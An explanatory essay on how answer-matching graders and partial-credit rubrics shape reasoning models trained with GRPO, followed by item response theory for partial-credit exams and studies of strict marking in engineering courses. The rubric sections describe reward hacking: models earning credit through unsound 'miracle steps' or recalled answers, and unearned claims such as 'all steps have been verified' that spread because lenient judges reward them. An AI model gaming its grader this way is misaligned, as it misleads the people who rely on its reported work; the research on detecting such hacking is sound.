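# What answer-matching graders teach reasoning models compared with partial credit rubrics

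## How a grade becomes a training signal

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "reasoning system" for much the same thing.) Developers make such models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this training successfully. All major general-purpose models now go through this training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

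The simplest way to grade a reasoning model's work in mathematics is with an answer-matching grader, which compares the final answer with a reference answer, gives 1 or 0, and ignores the rest of the solution. The alternative is a partial credit rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a marker checks one by one, so good working still earns some credit when the final answer is wrong. During training, the algorithm uses the score to change the model that produced the work.

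### What each grader checks

Lambert illustrates answer matching with the problem of summing all primes below 20. The model lists the eight primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box, using a typesetting command that makes the final answer easy to find. A short program extracts the boxed number, compares it with 77 and returns a reward of 1. Because the program checks only the boxed number, it would also return 1 if everything before the box were nonsense.

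Training on checks of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training language models, in which a verification function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This function replaced the learned reward model that scores responses in the older method of training on human preferences. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first meant to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name covers more, since some tasks have a reliable check but no single right answer. For instance, many different programs can pass the same software tests. Tests and answer matchers are both outcome graders, meaning that they assess only the final product. Some code graders give a form of partial credit by scoring in proportion to the number of tests passed, but they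 still assess only the final product.

A rubric needs somebody to write the criteria and somebody to decide whether a solution meets them. In training the second job usually falls to an LLM judge, a language model that reads the solution and ticks or crosses each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics in this way to train models on medical and scientific questions. They write the reward for a response $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$ as

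$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if it does not. In words, the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. Their rubrics had between 7 and 20 criteria per question, and in the version with fixed weights an "essential" criterion counted 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. They also tried a looser arrangement, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score.

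Gunjal and colleagues point out that answer matching is a special case of their formula, a rubric whose only criterion is "the final answer is correct". The difference between the two graders is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a rubric in which one criterion has most of the weight will behave very much like an answer matcher.

### From the grade to the model

The method that turns grades into changes in the model is, in many of these experiments, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, introduced it. The model being trained (the policy) writes several complete solutions, or rollouts, to the same problem; DeepSeekMath took 64 per problem. The grader scores each rollout. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard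 deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Lambert describes the update as the direction in which the model's parameters would move to make a piece of text more likely, multiplied by a number for how good that text was. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way, making the text less likely. GRPO has further terms that limit how far the policy can move in one update, but the sign of the advantage determines whether a rollout becomes more or less likely.

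Because the formula subtracts the group's mean, a grade's effect depends on the other grades in the group. Training reinforces a solution graded eight out of ten only if the group's mean is below eight. If every rollout in the group gets the same grade, every advantage is zero and the grades contribute nothing to training. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, so *OR Else* (2026) sets a small positive minimum for the standard deviation.) This can happen with rubrics as well as with answer matching. At one checkpoint in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, all eight responses to a prompt earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups.

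With one grade per solution, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or part of one) in that solution. If a solution has nine sound lines and one bad one, all ten become more likely or less likely together. A rubric can change the size of the advantage, but every token still gets the same one. The judge may check each criterion separately, but the formula adds the results into a single number before the algorithm uses them, so the update does not single out the line that earned the marks. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its step onwards, which allows credit to vary within a solution.

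Finally, GRPO can only raise or lower the likelihood of responses the policy already produces. DeepSeekMath reports that after training, its model's majority vote over several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. It interprets this as training having promoted correct responses already within the model's range, without improving its fundamental abilities. One small model from 2024 isn't enough to show whether this holds for current systems. Still, a grader can only score the rollouts it is given, so if most of the right answers among them come from shaky reasoning, an answer matcher will promote that reasoning.

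### One problem, four solutions

Take the problem "How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" The answer is 467. Suppose the policy writes four solutions.

- A counts 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, notes that the 66 multiples of 15 are in both counts, and works out 333 + 200 − 66 = 467.
- B has the same argument line for line, but slips in the last sum and gets 477.
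- C remarks that a little under half of the numbers ought to qualify, and then states that the answer is 467.
- D adds 3 and 5, divides 1,000 by 8, and answers 125.

A ten-point rubric for this problem might give 1 point for stating a single whole number as the answer, 2 if that number is 467, 3 for deriving the counts 333 and 200, and 4 for showing that 66 numbers are in both counts and subtracting the 66 once.

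| Solution | Answer match | Advantage | Rubric mark | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound and right | 1 | +1 | 10 | +1.24 |
| B: sound, with a slip | 0 | −1 | 8 | +0.69 |
| C: right by a leap | 1 | +1 | 3 | −0.69 |
| D: wrong throughout | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1.24 |

Under answer matching the mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of plus or minus 1. The rubric marks have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.64, so A gets (10 − 5.5) / 3.64, or about +1.24. Dividing all the marks by ten, as the reward formula does, leaves the advantages where they are, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts. Dividing by one fewer makes every advantage a little smaller and changes no signs.)

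Both graders make the policy more likely to write A and less likely to write D. Answer matching also makes it less likely to write B, which is A with one wrong digit, and more likely to write C, which contains no argument. The rubric does the reverse for B and C. This difference is the whole case for partial credit, and it holds if the judge applies the rubric correctly.

The result also depends on the weights. With these four solutions, B scores above the average exactly when the working carries more weight than the answer, as it does here, with 7 points against 2. A rubric with 6 points for the answer and 3 for the working would give 10, 4, 7 and 1, and would push B down and C up just as answer matching does. Some marking schemes don't need such carefully chosen weights. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a study of how reasoning models produce and evaluate solutions, uses a scale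 for school word problems that gives 3 for sound and accurate work, 2 for correct reasoning with a minor calculation error, 1 for a right answer with a serious fault in the reasoning, and 0 for work that is wrong throughout. On that scale the four solutions would get 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the signs would match those in the table.

A response's advantage also depends on the other responses in its group. Suppose the policy is failing at a hard problem and writes one B and three Ds. An answer matcher gives four zeros, so the algorithm gets no training signal from the group. The rubric gives 8, 1, 1 and 1, and B's advantage is +1.73. Now suppose the policy has become good at the problem and writes three As and one B. The rubric gives 10, 10, 10 and 8, and B's advantage is −1.73. B would have the same advantage under answer matching, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, because dividing by the standard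 deviation makes the rubric's two-mark gap count as much as a total failure.

Lambert discusses a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, B would then get −0.15 from the rubric and −0.75 from the answer matcher, so partial credit would make B's penalty smaller. Lambert says the drawback is that problems on which only a few rollouts succeed then count for less, and the model may learn the most from those problems.

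### How each grader goes wrong

A false positive is wrong work that the grader credits. For a whole solution, this means a right answer reached by unsound reasoning, as in C. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term in this sense. It describes six kinds of failure and treats "Miracle Steps" as the most critical. It reports a correlation between these steps and models recalling an answer without deriving it. Such recall would be a shortcut, a way to earn the reward without doing the reasoning that the task was meant to require.

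A false negative is correct work that the grader rejects. Answer matching produces one when the answer is right but the program cannot recognise it, for example because the solution has "one half" where the reference has 0.5. B's working is good, but an answer matcher checks only the final number, and 477 is wrong, so rejecting B is not a false negative for that grader.

With a rubric, these errors can occur at every criterion, and one may be enough to undo the benefit. Suppose a lenient judge reads C, assumes that a model that got 467 must have dealt with the overlap, and ticks the four-point criterion. C now has 7 marks, the group's mean rises to 6.5, and C's advantage becomes positive. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges err, using the majority vote of three stronger models as the standard. On science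 questions, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive one, wrongly credited 5.5% and wrongly rejected 2.4%. Both judges leaned towards leniency, which is the more dangerous direction if the concern is solutions like C.

Rubrics also produce false negatives, often because of how they are written. The problem above can also be solved by noting that exactly 7 of any 15 consecutive numbers are divisible by 3 or 5. The first 990 numbers therefore contain 66 × 7 = 462, and the last ten contain 5 more, for a total of 467. A judge who followed the ten-point rubric to the letter would give this solution 3 marks, the same as C, because it never counts 333 or 200 and never subtracts an overlap. The expert annotators in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found this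 fault in model-written rubrics, where partial credit tended to follow the official solution's path. Their most significant complaint, however, was that many of the rubrics gave credit for merely stating a lemma or formula. The grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026), which concerns a small model trained to write proofs, are meant to address both faults. The judge must map a different but valid method onto equivalent checkpoints, and may credit an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it adequately.

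A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward poor work because the rubric leaves something out. The ten-point rubric doesn't penalise false statements, so a solution could include all of A's lines, add that every multiple of 3 is odd, and still score 10 out of 10. Mahmoud and colleagues use two comparisons to separate this problem from judge error. If stronger judges using the same rubric reject what the training judge credited, the training judge was at fault. The rubric is at fault when strong judges prefer a response while using it but think the response is worse overall without it.

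### Grading to measure and grading to teach

Grading errors would do little harm if grades were used only for measurement. A grader that errs on one solution in a hundred will misstate a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point, without changing the solutions. But in training, if a wrongly credited solution scores above its group's average, the policy becomes more likely to write similar solutions, which the grader will credit again. *DeepSeekMath* observes that existing algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and that even a dataset of step-by-step judgments by well-trained annotators contained roughly 20% incorrect labels.

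How much harm an error does therefore depends on whether the policy can do anything to bring it about. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as a sum of three parts,

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. If the bias adds the same amount to every rollout, GRPO removes it when it subtracts the mean. Random noise makes learning slower and less steady, but favours no particular habit. The trouble comes from bias that depends on the text. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, lists several known biases of LLM judges, among them a preference for longer responses and a weakness in assessing problems that the judge itself cannot solve. If a closing sentence such as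 "all steps have been verified" wins an extra mark, then of two equally bad solutions the one with that sentence has the higher advantage, and the sentence spreads. *OPD Before RL* reports judges giving high scores to responses that made claims of this kind.

Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Because the training reward alone can't reveal this, researchers need a second grader that isn't used in training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's responses every 20 steps. A widening gap between their scores is a warning sign, while a constant gap may mean only that one judge is stricter. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, and the paper does not treat its scores as the truth.

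Examiners mostly want to measure what students know, but examinations also teach. A mark doesn't change a student the way an update changes a model's policy, but some students who hear how their work will be marked prepare and write accordingly. A marking rule can measure well but teach badly, or the reverse, so for both examinations and training runs we need to know what behavior the rule makes more likely, as well as whether it ranks students or models accurately.

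## Partial credit scoring in examinations

Psychologists have studied partial credit as a measurement problem since at least the 1960s. In *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, Samejima (1969) worked out how to estimate ability from questions with several possible scores and compared the method's precision with that of right-or-wrong scoring. The work belongs to item response theory, a family of statistical models that link a person's ability to the chance of each possible score on a question, or item. Researchers can use these models to calculate how precisely a partial mark measures ability, and for which students.

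### Ability, difficulty and guessing

The theory represents ability as a single number, $\theta$, which researchers cannot observe and must infer from scores. They often set the scale so that the average student is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each item a difficulty $b$ on the same scale as ability. The probability of a right answer is

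$$P(\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

A student whose ability $\theta$ equals the question's difficulty $b$ has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and 88% when it is two units above. The odds of a right answer are $e^{\theta-b}$.

Rasch's model treats all items as equally good at separating stronger students from weaker ones. The two-parameter model relaxes this by multiplying $\theta-b$ by a slope $a$, so that on a steep item students go from mostly wrong to mostly right over a narrow range of ability. The three-parameter model adds a floor $c$ for guessing:

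$$P(\theta)=c+(1-c)\,\frac{e^{a(\theta-b)}}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}$$

On a multiple-choice question with four equally tempting options, $c$ is about 0.25. A student two units below the difficulty then has a 34% chance of a right answer, where Rasch's model gives 12%. (Some examiners try to discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers.)

The guessing floor makes a right answer less informative. Item information measures how fast the chances of the different scores change with ability, relative to the random variation in scores among students of equal ability. For a Rasch item it is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of a right answer. It peaks at 0.25 when the student has an even chance, and falls towards zero when the student is almost sure to succeed or fail. For a student two units below the item's difficulty, the information is 0.105. Adding a guessing floor of 0.25 reduces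 it to 0.028, because many of the right answers at that level are luck. If a student's answers to different items are independent given ability, the information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total.

### From two scores to several

Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, extended Rasch's model to items with ordered scores from 0 to $m$. The derivation looks at two neighbouring scores at a time. Among students who score either $k-1$ or $k$, the chance of the higher score is a Rasch probability with its own threshold $b_k$:

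$$\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}+P_k}=\frac{e^{\theta-b_k}}{1+e^{\theta-b_k}}$$

Rearranging gives $P_k = P_{k-1}\,e^{\theta-b_k}$, so each score's probability is a multiple of the one below it. For an item scored 0, 1 or 2,

$$P_1=P_0\,e^{\theta-b_1},\qquad P_2=P_1\,e^{\theta-b_2}=P_0\,e^{2\theta-b_1-b_2}$$

The three probabilities must add up to 1, and this fixes $P_0$. The general formula follows in the same way:

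$$P_j=\frac{\exp\sum_{k=1}^{j}(\theta-b_k)}{1+\sum_{r=1}^{m}\exp\sum_{k=1}^{r}(\theta-b_k)}$$

For $j=0$ the numerator is 1, and with only two possible scores the formula reduces to Rasch's model. The threshold $b_k$ is the ability at which scores $k-1$ and $k$ are equally likely. As in Rasch's model, a student's total mark contains all the information about ability in the scores, so two students with the same total on the same items get the same estimate, however their marks are spread across the items.

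*A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (Muraki, 1992) introduced a model without that last property. The model still compares neighbouring scores but gives each item a slope, so a mark on an item with a steeper slope counts for more in the ability estimate.

Samejima's graded response model instead uses a two-parameter curve for the chance of scoring at least 1, another for at least 2, and so on. It subtracts the second from the first to get the chance of scoring exactly 1. Its thresholds have to be in ascending order to avoid negative probabilities, while those of the partial credit model can be in any order.

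Another model, the sequential model, is meant for tasks in which each part depends on the one before. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, gives the example of a mathematics task with three components, where a student who fails the first cannot go on to the second. The same two thresholds, −1 and +1, mean something different in each model. For a student of ability 0, with all slopes equal to 1, the chances are as follows.

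| Model | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Graded response | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Sequential | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

Verhelst and Verstralen argue that partial credit thresholds cannot justifiably be read as the difficulties of successive steps in a solution, although Masters introduced the model with a rationale of that sort. In their view, the model suits sums of yes-or-no results that need not be independent of one another. A small calculation supports them. If two separate parts are each a Rasch item of difficulty 0 and their marks are added, the chances of scoring 0, 1 and 2 are in the ratio $1 : 2e^{\theta} : e^{2\theta}$, which is a partial credit item with thresholds of −0.69 and +0.69. The thresholds differ even though both parts are equally hard and neither comes first. A list of criteria that a marker ticks and adds up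 is closer to this example than to a sequence of steps.

### What a partial mark reveals

Penfield illustrates the theory with an item scored 0, 1 or 2, whose curves for adjacent scores cross at abilities −1 and +1. Under the partial credit model, a test-taker of ability 0 has probabilities of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21 of scoring 0, 1 and 2, a ratio of $1 : e : 1$.

The information in a partial credit item is the variance of the score among students of the same ability. At ability 0 the average score is 1, and a student lands one mark away from it with probability 0.42, so the information is 0.42. If the examiner gives credit only for full marks, scores 0 and 1 become indistinguishable, and the formula for any two-valued score applies:

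$$I=\frac{(P_2')^2}{P_2(1-P_2)}$$

Here $P_2'$ is the rate at which the chance of full marks rises with ability. At ability 0, $P_2'$ is 0.21 and the information is 0.27. The same calculation at other abilities gives this table.

| Ability | Chances of 0, 1 and 2 | Information with partial credit | Information with full marks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
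| 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| +1 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| +2 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Partial credit hardly matters for strong students, because they seldom score 0, so the examiner loses little by merging 0 with 1. It adds the most information about students who cannot yet finish the problems. At ability −2, ten items of this kind give a standard error of about 0.65 with partial credit and 1.60 without. An examiner who counted only full marks would need about sixty items to match the precision of ten items scored with partial credit.

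(Penfield gives as a general rule that information is greatest where neighbouring curves cross. This item is an exception, with its single peak at 0, midway between the crossings. Two separate peaks appear only when the thresholds are more than about 2.8 apart.)

These figures assume a slope of 1, and an item with a lower slope gives less information. In Muraki's model, the information is the variance of the score multiplied by the square of the slope. With a slope of 0.7 and the same thresholds, the information at ability 0 falls from 0.42 to 0.24, slightly below the maximum for a right-or-wrong item with a slope of 1. So an examiner can't assume that an item with more possible scores is more informative than a different item with fewer. The theory does guarantee that, on the same item with error-free marking, keeping the scores separate never gives less information than merging them.

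### Results from real tests

Muraki tried the models on data from 3,679 grade 8 students who answered 16 mathematics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of attainment in American schools. Twelve items were right-or-wrong, and the other four had between three and six possible scores. Allowing a separate slope for each item added 16 parameters and improved the fit considerably, reducing minus twice the log likelihood, the usual measure of misfit, from 69,688 to 68,748. The items with several scores tended to have lower slopes than the right-or-wrong ones. Muraki explains that the spacing of the thresholds accounts for some of these items' power to discriminate, so a low slope doesn't by itself mean a poor item. However, the lower slopes do mean that the gains in the table above can't be used to forecast the gains for any particular examination.

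Donoghue (1994), in *An Empirical Examination of the IRT Information of Polytomously Scored Reading Items*, applied the generalized partial credit model to the NAEP reading assessment. *Information Functions of the Generalized Partial Credit Model* extended the analysis to the NAEP writing items.

Examiners face a harder question about whether written answers are worth their cost, since machines can mark multiple-choice questions for almost nothing. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, fitted item response models to data from the Advanced Placement examinations in chemistry and United States history, which test secondary school students on university-level material. They found that the written part added little information beyond the multiple-choice part. *Improving the Information Value of Performance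 Items in Large Scale Assessments* (1997) questioned whether the long written answers in NAEP were useful enough to justify the heavy spending on marking them.

This is a serious objection to written examinations as instruments of measurement, but only indirectly to partial credit. Lukhele and colleagues compared two kinds of question, whereas the worked item above compares two ways of marking one question. Once an examiner has decided to set a written problem and pay somebody to read the answers, discarding the partial marks saves little and loses information. How much the finding matters also depends on what the examination is for. If both parts of a test measure nearly the same ability, the second part will add little, however good it is. But an examiner who wants to know whether students can construct an argument may still want to see them do it, even if their multiple-choice results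 predict fairly well whether they can.

### Markers who disagree

Two markers may give different marks to the same half-finished solution, which doesn't happen when answers are marked against a multiple-choice key. One marker may be consistently harsher than the other, or both may be equally harsh on average but give different marks to particular scripts. These problems have different remedies, and a correlation between markers detects only the second. If one marker gives every script exactly one mark less than the other, their marks correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

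Many-facet Rasch models deal with consistent harshness by adding a severity $s$ for each marker. In the partial credit version,

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta-b_k-s$$

On the worked item, a student of ability 0 averages 1 mark from a neutral marker. With a marker of severity 1, the student's chances of scoring 0, 1 and 2 marks become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the average drops to 0.60. A student of ability −1 would have the same chances with the neutral marker. An examiner who ignores severity would therefore underrate the severe marker's students by one unit of ability.

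Statistical software can estimate the markers' severities together with the abilities and the thresholds, but only if the marking design connects the markers. They might mark some of the same scripts, or each mark different questions from the same students. If only one marker reads a school's scripts, low marks could come from a severe marker or from weak students, and no model can separate the two. The correction also assumes that a marker is equally severe with everyone. If a marker is fair to the textbook method but harsh on unfamiliar ones, subtracting the average severity would overcorrect for students who used the textbook method and undercorrect for those who used unfamiliar ones.

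Random disagreement can't be subtracted. If the marker of the worked item always recognises a complete solution but swaps the scores 0 and 1 for a fifth of the other answers, the information at ability 0 falls from 0.42 to 0.32, compared with 0.27 when only complete solutions earn credit. At ability −2 it falls from 0.23 to 0.10, compared with 0.04. The errors remove about 70% of the information gained from partial credit at both levels. Partial credit depends on judging half-finished solutions well, and these are often the hardest to judge. A second reading reduces the marking error but provides no new work by the student, so examiners who treat two readings as independent items overstate their precision.

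### Middle scores that go wrong

A middle score isn't useful if hardly anyone earns it, even when marking is perfectly consistent. On one of Muraki's three-score items, 64% of students got the lowest score, 35% the highest and only 1% the one in between. On another item with six possible scores, no student got the fifth, so Muraki analysed it as a five-score item. Each extra score adds a threshold to estimate, and a few dozen students provide little data for estimating it. Penfield notes that researchers have obtained stable estimates for the partial credit model with samples of around 300, and suggests using models without a separate slope for each item when the sample is below about 400.

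When a middle score is rare, the thresholds can be in reverse order. If the worked item had its first threshold at +1 and its second at −1, a student of ability 0 would have a 42% chance of scoring zero, 16% of scoring one mark and 42% of scoring two. Partial credit would then raise the information at that ability by only 16%, compared with 58% when the thresholds are in order. The item may still separate students well, but it would work almost like a right-or-wrong question.

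Researchers disagree about whether reversed thresholds are a fault. Muraki treats them as legitimate, since a threshold only marks the ability at which two neighbouring scores are equally likely, and in the model higher scores still go with higher ability. David Andrich, whose rating scale model Masters extended, regards reversal as evidence that the grades are not working as intended. With the grades fail, pass, credit and distinction, reversed thresholds could mean that a student on the border between pass and credit has higher ability than one on the border between credit and distinction. Andrich's objection matters if the examiner wants each grade to correspond to a band of ability, but Muraki's reading seems enough if the examiner only wants to estimate ability from the total score.

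A worse fault is a score that doesn't follow the order of ability. If an examiner gives one mark for quoting a formula, weak students who have memorised it get 1, while abler students who try their own method and fail get 0. Fitting the partial credit model doesn't reveal this by itself, because the model fixes the order in advance by multiplying ability by 1 for a score of 1, by 2 for a score of 2, and so on. Muraki points out that the model is a special case of the nominal response model, in which researchers estimate the multiplier for each score, called its slope, from the data. The scores follow the order of ability only if the slopes increase from each score to the next, so fitting the more general model is a way to check the mark scheme.

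An examiner who finds a useless middle score can merge it with a neighbour. Samejima's model still holds after the merge, because the curves for "at least 1" and "at least 2" don't depend on each other and the examiner just drops one. But in the partial credit model, if scores 0 and 1 on the worked item are merged, the chance of full marks no longer follows a Rasch curve. A researcher who refits the merged data as if it did will get somewhat distorted estimates.

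### Fixed thresholds and changing students

All these calculations concern a single ability, on a scale that Samejima admitted has no natural unit or origin. Researchers can rank three students, but without an outside criterion they cannot say whether the first and second are further apart than the second and third. The calculations also treat the thresholds as properties of the item that stay fixed while people take the test. This is reasonable for a single sitting, when students have little chance to adapt, but less so once they know the mark scheme and prepare for it.

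Suppose students learn that writing down the right formula earns the first mark on the worked item, and half of those who would have scored 0 now score 1. Among students of ability 0, the average mark rises from 1.00 to 1.11. An examiner still using the old thresholds would estimate their ability at about 0.25, although it is still 0.

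## University courses that changed how solutions are marked

Several engineering teachers at Michigan State University suspected that their students were learning how to earn marks more than they were learning the subject. Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald (2019), in *A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses*, describe a strategy they call "maximize partial credit". A student memorises worked problems from homework, lectures and old examinations, picks the one that looks most like the examination question, and writes it out with enough changes to make it seem relevant. Markers who give credit for a "correct approach" often can't tell this from understanding, so the student passes and sees no reason to study differently.

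*Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes in Statics and Mechanics* (Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon, 2020) gives an example from a similar course at Cornell University. Some problems about twisted shafts are statically indeterminate, meaning that they can't be solved from the balance of forces alone. Under a typical mark scheme, a student who never notices this can still get many of the marks by writing some equations for equilibrium and some for the angle of twist.

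The Michigan State diagnosis is based on informal classroom experiments and hundreds of conversations with students. It is plausible and comes from people who mark many scripts, but nobody counted how many of the course's marks came from memorised fragments. Averill and colleagues did measure how students performed after a semester in which such fragments earned no marks.

### The Michigan State experiment

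In autumn 2016, some sections of a second-year course in mechanics of materials adopted a new rule with only three possible marks for each problem. A right answer with a complete, readable solution earned 100%. A wrong answer earned 80% if it resulted only from one or two minor errors, such as a slip in algebra or a wrong unit. A conceptual error earned 0. Markers at first gave only 100% or 0, and students who wanted the 80% had to find their own mistake and appeal in writing.

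Under this rule, a right answer needs a solution to support it, which makes the rule different from answer matching. Of the four solutions to the divisibility problem in the first section, A would get 100%, B would get 80%, and C and D would get nothing. B therefore scores higher than C, as it would under a good rubric. But a sound start that later goes wrong gets no credit, so the marks are less precise about weaker students than they would be with middle scores. Averill and colleagues accept that loss because they think giving credit for such starts teaches students to stop there.

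The marking rule was one part of a larger redesign. Students could attempt each midterm exam two or three times and keep their best score on each part. The first version of the course offered twelve exam sittings in a semester and the second offered ten, while the control sections had two midterms. The teachers wrote new problems for every sitting, stopped collecting homework, and taught a written procedure, "the Compass", for each type of problem. They later named the redesign SMART, for Supported Mastery Assessment using Repeated Testing.

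Instructor X taught the control sections, with 53 students in autumn 2016 and 107 in autumn 2017, and gave the usual partial credit for a correct approach. Instructors Y and Z taught 311 students under the new model between autumn 2016 and spring 2018. All the students had one attempt at a final exam that the team wrote and marked by the strict rule. Mean scores out of 100 were about 15 to 30 points higher in the new-model sections, and medians were 21 to 31 points higher.

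In autumn 2018, X also adopted the new model. The mean in X's section was 19 to 25 points higher than in X's earlier sections, and statistically indistinguishable from the mean in Y's.

### Other explanations for the gain

X's students caught up with Y's after X switched, which answers the most obvious objection, that Y and Z were simply better teachers. The finals had different questions each semester, and autumn 2018 had no control section, so an easier exam could account for some of the improvement. But it would have helped Y's students as well, so it doesn't explain why X's students caught up.

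Self-selection is harder to rule out, because the study compared ordinary class sections. In autumn 2017, the previous grade averages of X's and Y's students differed by more than chance would readily explain, although Averill and colleagues judged the differences too small to matter. Keener students may also have preferred one section in ways that grades don't show. Still, students would have had to sort themselves to a remarkable degree to produce a gap of 15 to 30 points.

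The repeated examinations are a more serious rival explanation. A student who sat all ten in the second version spent up to 15 hours solving problems under examination conditions, and Averill and colleagues think this practice probably played a large part. A course at the University of Illinois also tested students more often, replacing two midterms with seven fortnightly quizzes and keeping the same final, according to the teacher's account in *Frequent testing*. Morphew, Silva and colleagues (2019) report in *Frequent mastery testing with second-chance exams leads to enhanced student learning* that students under the new schedule scored seven percentage points higher, and that the advantage remained after controlling for ability. The gain at Michigan State was much larger, but seven points is enough to suggest that more frequent testing, with second chances, accounts for a good part of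 it.

The strict marking of the final also makes the gap hard to interpret. Suppose one student gets most of the way through ten problems but makes a conceptual error in five of them. That student gets at most 50 under the strict rule, but might get 80 from a generous marker. A second student solves six problems, leaves four blank, and gets 60 either way. Students in the new sections had spent a semester learning to work like the second student, and the control students had not. Some of the gap may therefore come from examination technique. Finishing problems and checking answers are useful habits for an engineer, but they don't amount to a better grasp of mechanics.

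Averill and colleagues don't recommend the marking rule by itself. They write that a stricter partial credit structure alone would "send a shock wave through the system".

### Results from other courses

Three other courses allow a comparison. Ritz and colleagues based their trial at Cornell on the Michigan State model, and *A New Assessment Model, Modified for Use in Dynamics* (Recktenwald, Bush and Averill, 2020) describes the model's use in another course at Michigan State. *Adapted Mastery Grading for Statics* (Craugh, 2017) describes an earlier trial, in autumn 2015, that borrowed its design from a different university. Students in three sections at the United States Naval Academy had to retake any problem that they had not solved almost perfectly.

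| Course | Students (strict, usual) | Marking of the shared test | Result for the strict sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics of materials, Averill and colleagues | 311, 160 | Strict | Means 15 to 30 points higher |
| Statics and mechanics, Ritz and colleagues | 93, 114 | Both ways | 5.5 points higher with strict marking, 3.6 with generous |
| Dynamics, Recktenwald and colleagues | 89, 85 | Strict, one problem | 68.5% competent, against 27.1% |
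| Statics, Craugh | 47, 180 | Partial credit | Similar spread of scores |

Neither of the Cornell differences was statistically significant. The p-value for the strict marks, 0.0508, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 11 points, the top of which is still below the smallest gap in means at Michigan State. A separate test of statics concepts also showed no effect of section. If anything, the circumstances favoured the strict section, which had an experienced lecturer while the control section had a novice. Students who knew about the experiment could also change sections if their timetables allowed.

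Ritz and colleagues marked the same scripts both with partial credit and strictly, so their figures also bear on the argument about fragments. Both sections depended on partial credit to almost the same extent. Under strict marking, the strict section's mean fell by 16.0 points, from 67.5 to 51.5, and the control section's by 17.9, from 63.9 to 46.0. Strict marking removes the marks earned for incomplete or faulty work, so the strict section should have lost much less than the control section if a semester of strict marking had taught its students to finish problems.

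Ritz and colleagues think Cornell's results probably differed from Michigan State's mainly because Cornell gave fewer examinations. Cornell students had only two midterms, the first in the sixth week, and could retake only parts of each. All three versions of a midterm fell within eight days, which left students little time to change how they studied. If this explanation is right, the marking rule does little without frequent testing.

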